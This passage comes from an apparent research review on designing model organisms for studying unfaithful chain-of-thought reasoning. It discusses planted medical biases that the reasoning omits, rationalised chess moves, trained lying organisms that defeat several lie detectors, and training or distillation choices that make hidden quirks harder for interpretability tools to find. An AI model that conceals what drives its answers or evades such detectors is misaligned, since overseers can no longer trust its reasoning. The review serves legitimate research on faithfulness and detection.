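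The average benefit was much smaller. Across the three medical biases, merging raised the combined score by 0.3 to 1.2 points over preference training alone. Reasoning naturalness improved for only one bias, from 95.3% to 98.2%, and fell slightly for the other two.

Merging also exposes a limitation of these scores, because the base model gets a perfect score for ability and naturalness despite having no planted fault. The scores measure resemblance to the base model, not to a frontier model's unfaithfulness. If builders trained a small instruction-tuned model with reinforcement learning on long reasoning, its naturalness score would even fall as it became more like a frontier reasoning model, because a judge could easily tell its reasoning from the base model's.

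For a faithfulness testbed, the control model is probably a better comparison. If a judge can tell the testbed from the control on ordinary problems, inducing unfaithfulness has changed something besides the intended fault. Builders who merge should also repeat the faithfulness checks at their chosen $q$, since reducing the weight change by a fifth doesn't necessarily reduce answer locking by a fifth.

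### What reinforcement learning does to a planted fault

Reinforcement learning would make a testbed's training more like that of reasoning models, but it may remove a fault that fine-tuning introduced. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics solutions containing deliberate errors. They varied the kind of error, its position and the share of corrupted solutions. Some solutions gave the right answer after wrong reasoning, much as training data for an unfaithful testbed might.

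After fine-tuning on clean solutions, the model solved 43.6% of problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with an average of 13.8% for models fine-tuned on entirely corrupted solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst corrupted model finished only 1.8 points below the one fine-tuned on clean solutions.

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of the reasoning, and that reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. But their results are about answers, so the written steps may have stayed wrong, as they mostly did in the earlier maze experiments. Reinforcement learning might therefore remove a planted fault, or the fault might survive despite good accuracy scores. To find out, researchers have to rerun the tests that alter the reasoning, this time on the final model, because results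 from before reinforcement learning no longer apply.

### Letting the fault arise

Builders can also create conditions in which unfaithful reasoning might develop, without training the model on any misleading text. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, did this unintentionally when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess. One version learned mainly to name the best move immediately, and another mainly to write out the best sequence of four to six moves, counting both players', and estimate the result. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both versions for good answers on chess tasks.

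The two versions performed about equally well, but the first often wrote reasoning that was disconnected from its chosen move, while the second's reasoning remained largely consistent with its move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first model may have been good at choosing moves internally but poor at reasoning in words, and so tried to rationalise moves it had already chosen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on written reasoning also made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more faithful before reinforcement learning.

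The unfaithful reasoning in the chess result has a more plausible origin than unfaithful reasoning in a testbed whose prompt contains the answer, but the explanation for it is only a conjecture. A simple test would be to make the first model move without reasoning and see whether it chooses the same moves. The faithfulness measure is also limited. An AI judge checked only whether the reasoning agreed with the move, so the second model could have passed by choosing a move first and then justifying it well.

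*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studies models whose prompt instructions conflict with what reinforcement learning rewarded, and finds motivated reasoning in their chains of thought. The builders know what conflict they created, but they still have to find out how it affects each answer.

The medical organisms are a compromise between planting a fault and letting it arise. Wang and colleagues trained them to choose biased answers but didn't train them to write any reasoning. When the researchers later asked the organisms to think step by step, how often the reasoning behind a biased answer used the patient's characteristic depended greatly on the bias:

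| Planted bias | Biased answers whose reasoning uses the characteristic |
|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses for women | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 9% |

The silence about age is more informative than silence that builders have trained into the model. Builders can also check the cause by changing only the patient's age, but this check has to be strict. An organism with the age bias qualified if it chose the biased option for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of others. At those limits, Guan and colleagues' formula implies only that age caused at least half of the biased answers, so some of the silence may be accurate. Even if every answer in the other half omitted age, the corrected acknowledgement rate would be only about 18%.

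### The choices side by side

The table summarises what builders gain and lose by moving towards a more realistic design.

| More realistic choice | What it gains | What it costs | What recovers some of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model instead of training from scratch | Background knowledge, and the same prompts as the reference model | Unknown habits from earlier training | Run every check on the starting model and the control |
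| Natural language instead of symbols | Acknowledgements, doubts and paraphrases | The meaning of the text needs a judge | Label a sample by hand, and change one attribute of the prompt at a time |
| Long reasoning instead of one step | Truncation curves and corrections | One edit no longer identifies what produced the answer | Resample from several points, or use tasks that provably need written steps |
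| Preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning | Less damage to abilities and reasoning style | Less certainty that the planted behaviour has taken hold | Measure the behaviour with and without its trigger |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Training closer to that of frontier models | The planted fault may change or vanish | Repeat the tests that alter the reasoning on the final model |
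| Fault that arises from incentives | A plausible origin | The cause is only a hypothesis | Vary the incentive, and force answers before the reasoning |

Several of these choices can be combined, but it is better to introduce them one at a time. If a builder changes the model, the task and the training method together and the truncation curve changes, they won't know which of the three was responsible.

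### When the training method changes the conclusion

These choices can change a study's conclusions even when the model's visible behaviour stays the same. The best evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 61 organisms built from two models with about 1 billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

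The researchers installed each quirk in seven ways. In six of them, they trained a finished model using supervised fine-tuning on conversations, supervised fine-tuning on documents that describe the quirk, or preference training, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they put the quirk into the preference data that one model's developers had used in its ordinary post-training, and repeated that stage.

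The training was adjusted so that model organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the version made by ordinary post-training. Attempts to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity still varied widely in success between training methods, and a method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so the variation between methods is unlikely to be just noise.

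Putting the quirk into ordinary post-training usually made it harder to detect. Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in these organisms, compared with 41.1% across all the trained organisms. In at least one exception, a different tool found the Italian food quirk relatively easily in the version made this way.

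*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggested that adding unrelated data would make such quirks less conspicuous, but Szablewski and colleagues later found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the added data made the quirk harder to detect in two, made it easier to detect in two, and made little difference in four.

Distillation also made quirks hard to find and required fewer resources. The researchers trained a student model on an organism's outputs, always starting from a different base model than the organism's. The oracles' success rate fell to 16.3% on average, and to 6.0% when the original organism had come from preference training on a finished model. Distillation could help builders avoid artefacts of fine-tuning. In faithfulness research, however, a student can copy the organism's unfaithful text without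 copying the process that produced it, so the ground truth about the organism doesn't carry over to the student.

The retrained planted-rule organisms provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens, a tool that converts internal activity into likely words, tended to improve most on organisms that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. How much the naturalness of the reasoning changed didn't clearly predict how well the tool worked. The link with regained abilities is a correlation, and most of the nine methods they tested didn't show it.

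Neither study tests whether the training method changes a verdict about unfaithful reasoning. The quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* don't involve chains of thought, and 1-billion-parameter models may be a poor guide to larger ones. Still, it would be risky to assume that the training method doesn't affect faithfulness checks. A builder could test this by using supervised fine-tuning on one model and reinforcement learning on another to make both follow a professor's cue without mentioning it, matching their follow and acknowledgement rates, and comparing their truncation curves. If the curves differ, a match between one version and the reference model is a finding about that training method, not about small unfaithful models in general.

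### Whether the organism believes otherwise

Some testbeds are meant to represent a model that knowingly hides something, so their builders need to know what the model believes as well as what it does. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. A model trained to deny something might have come to believe its denial, or might have learned only to produce certain words in response to a question. The paper reviews seven families of public model organisms and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

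One kind of organism is meant to believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. Asking it directly reveals little, so Cooney and colleagues gave it tasks in which the belief matters, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier public organism trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. New organisms based on two reasoning models used the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases on average. An organism can hold the belief without getting a perfect score, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't reveal it.

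They made 13 new organisms and tested four lie detectors on them. The three detectors that used internal activity or answer probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained organisms. Fine-tuning seems to explain the drop for one detector, which still scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the gender behaviour. The other two did badly on that behaviour even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

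The fourth detector, a judge that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82, but the experiment's design favoured it. To check that the model organisms held the hidden beliefs, the researchers had discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of those beliefs. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it claims is itself a form of lie detection.

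This way of checking beliefs doesn't suit a testbed for unfaithful reasoning, where the chain of thought is the text in doubt. The new organisms' beliefs appear in their chain of thought, and their final answers contradict them. Tasks outside the training data are a better option. If the cue is a professor's opinion, the builders could ask the model in a separate conversation to predict its answer with and without that opinion. Accurate predictions would suggest that the model can represent the cue's effect, though not that it did so while answering.

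Many testbeds don't need a belief check. If the professor's opinion changed the model's answer and the model's reasoning leaves the professor out, the reasoning is unfaithful whether or not the model has any belief about why it chose that answer. Builders need the check when they describe the omission as concealment or deception.
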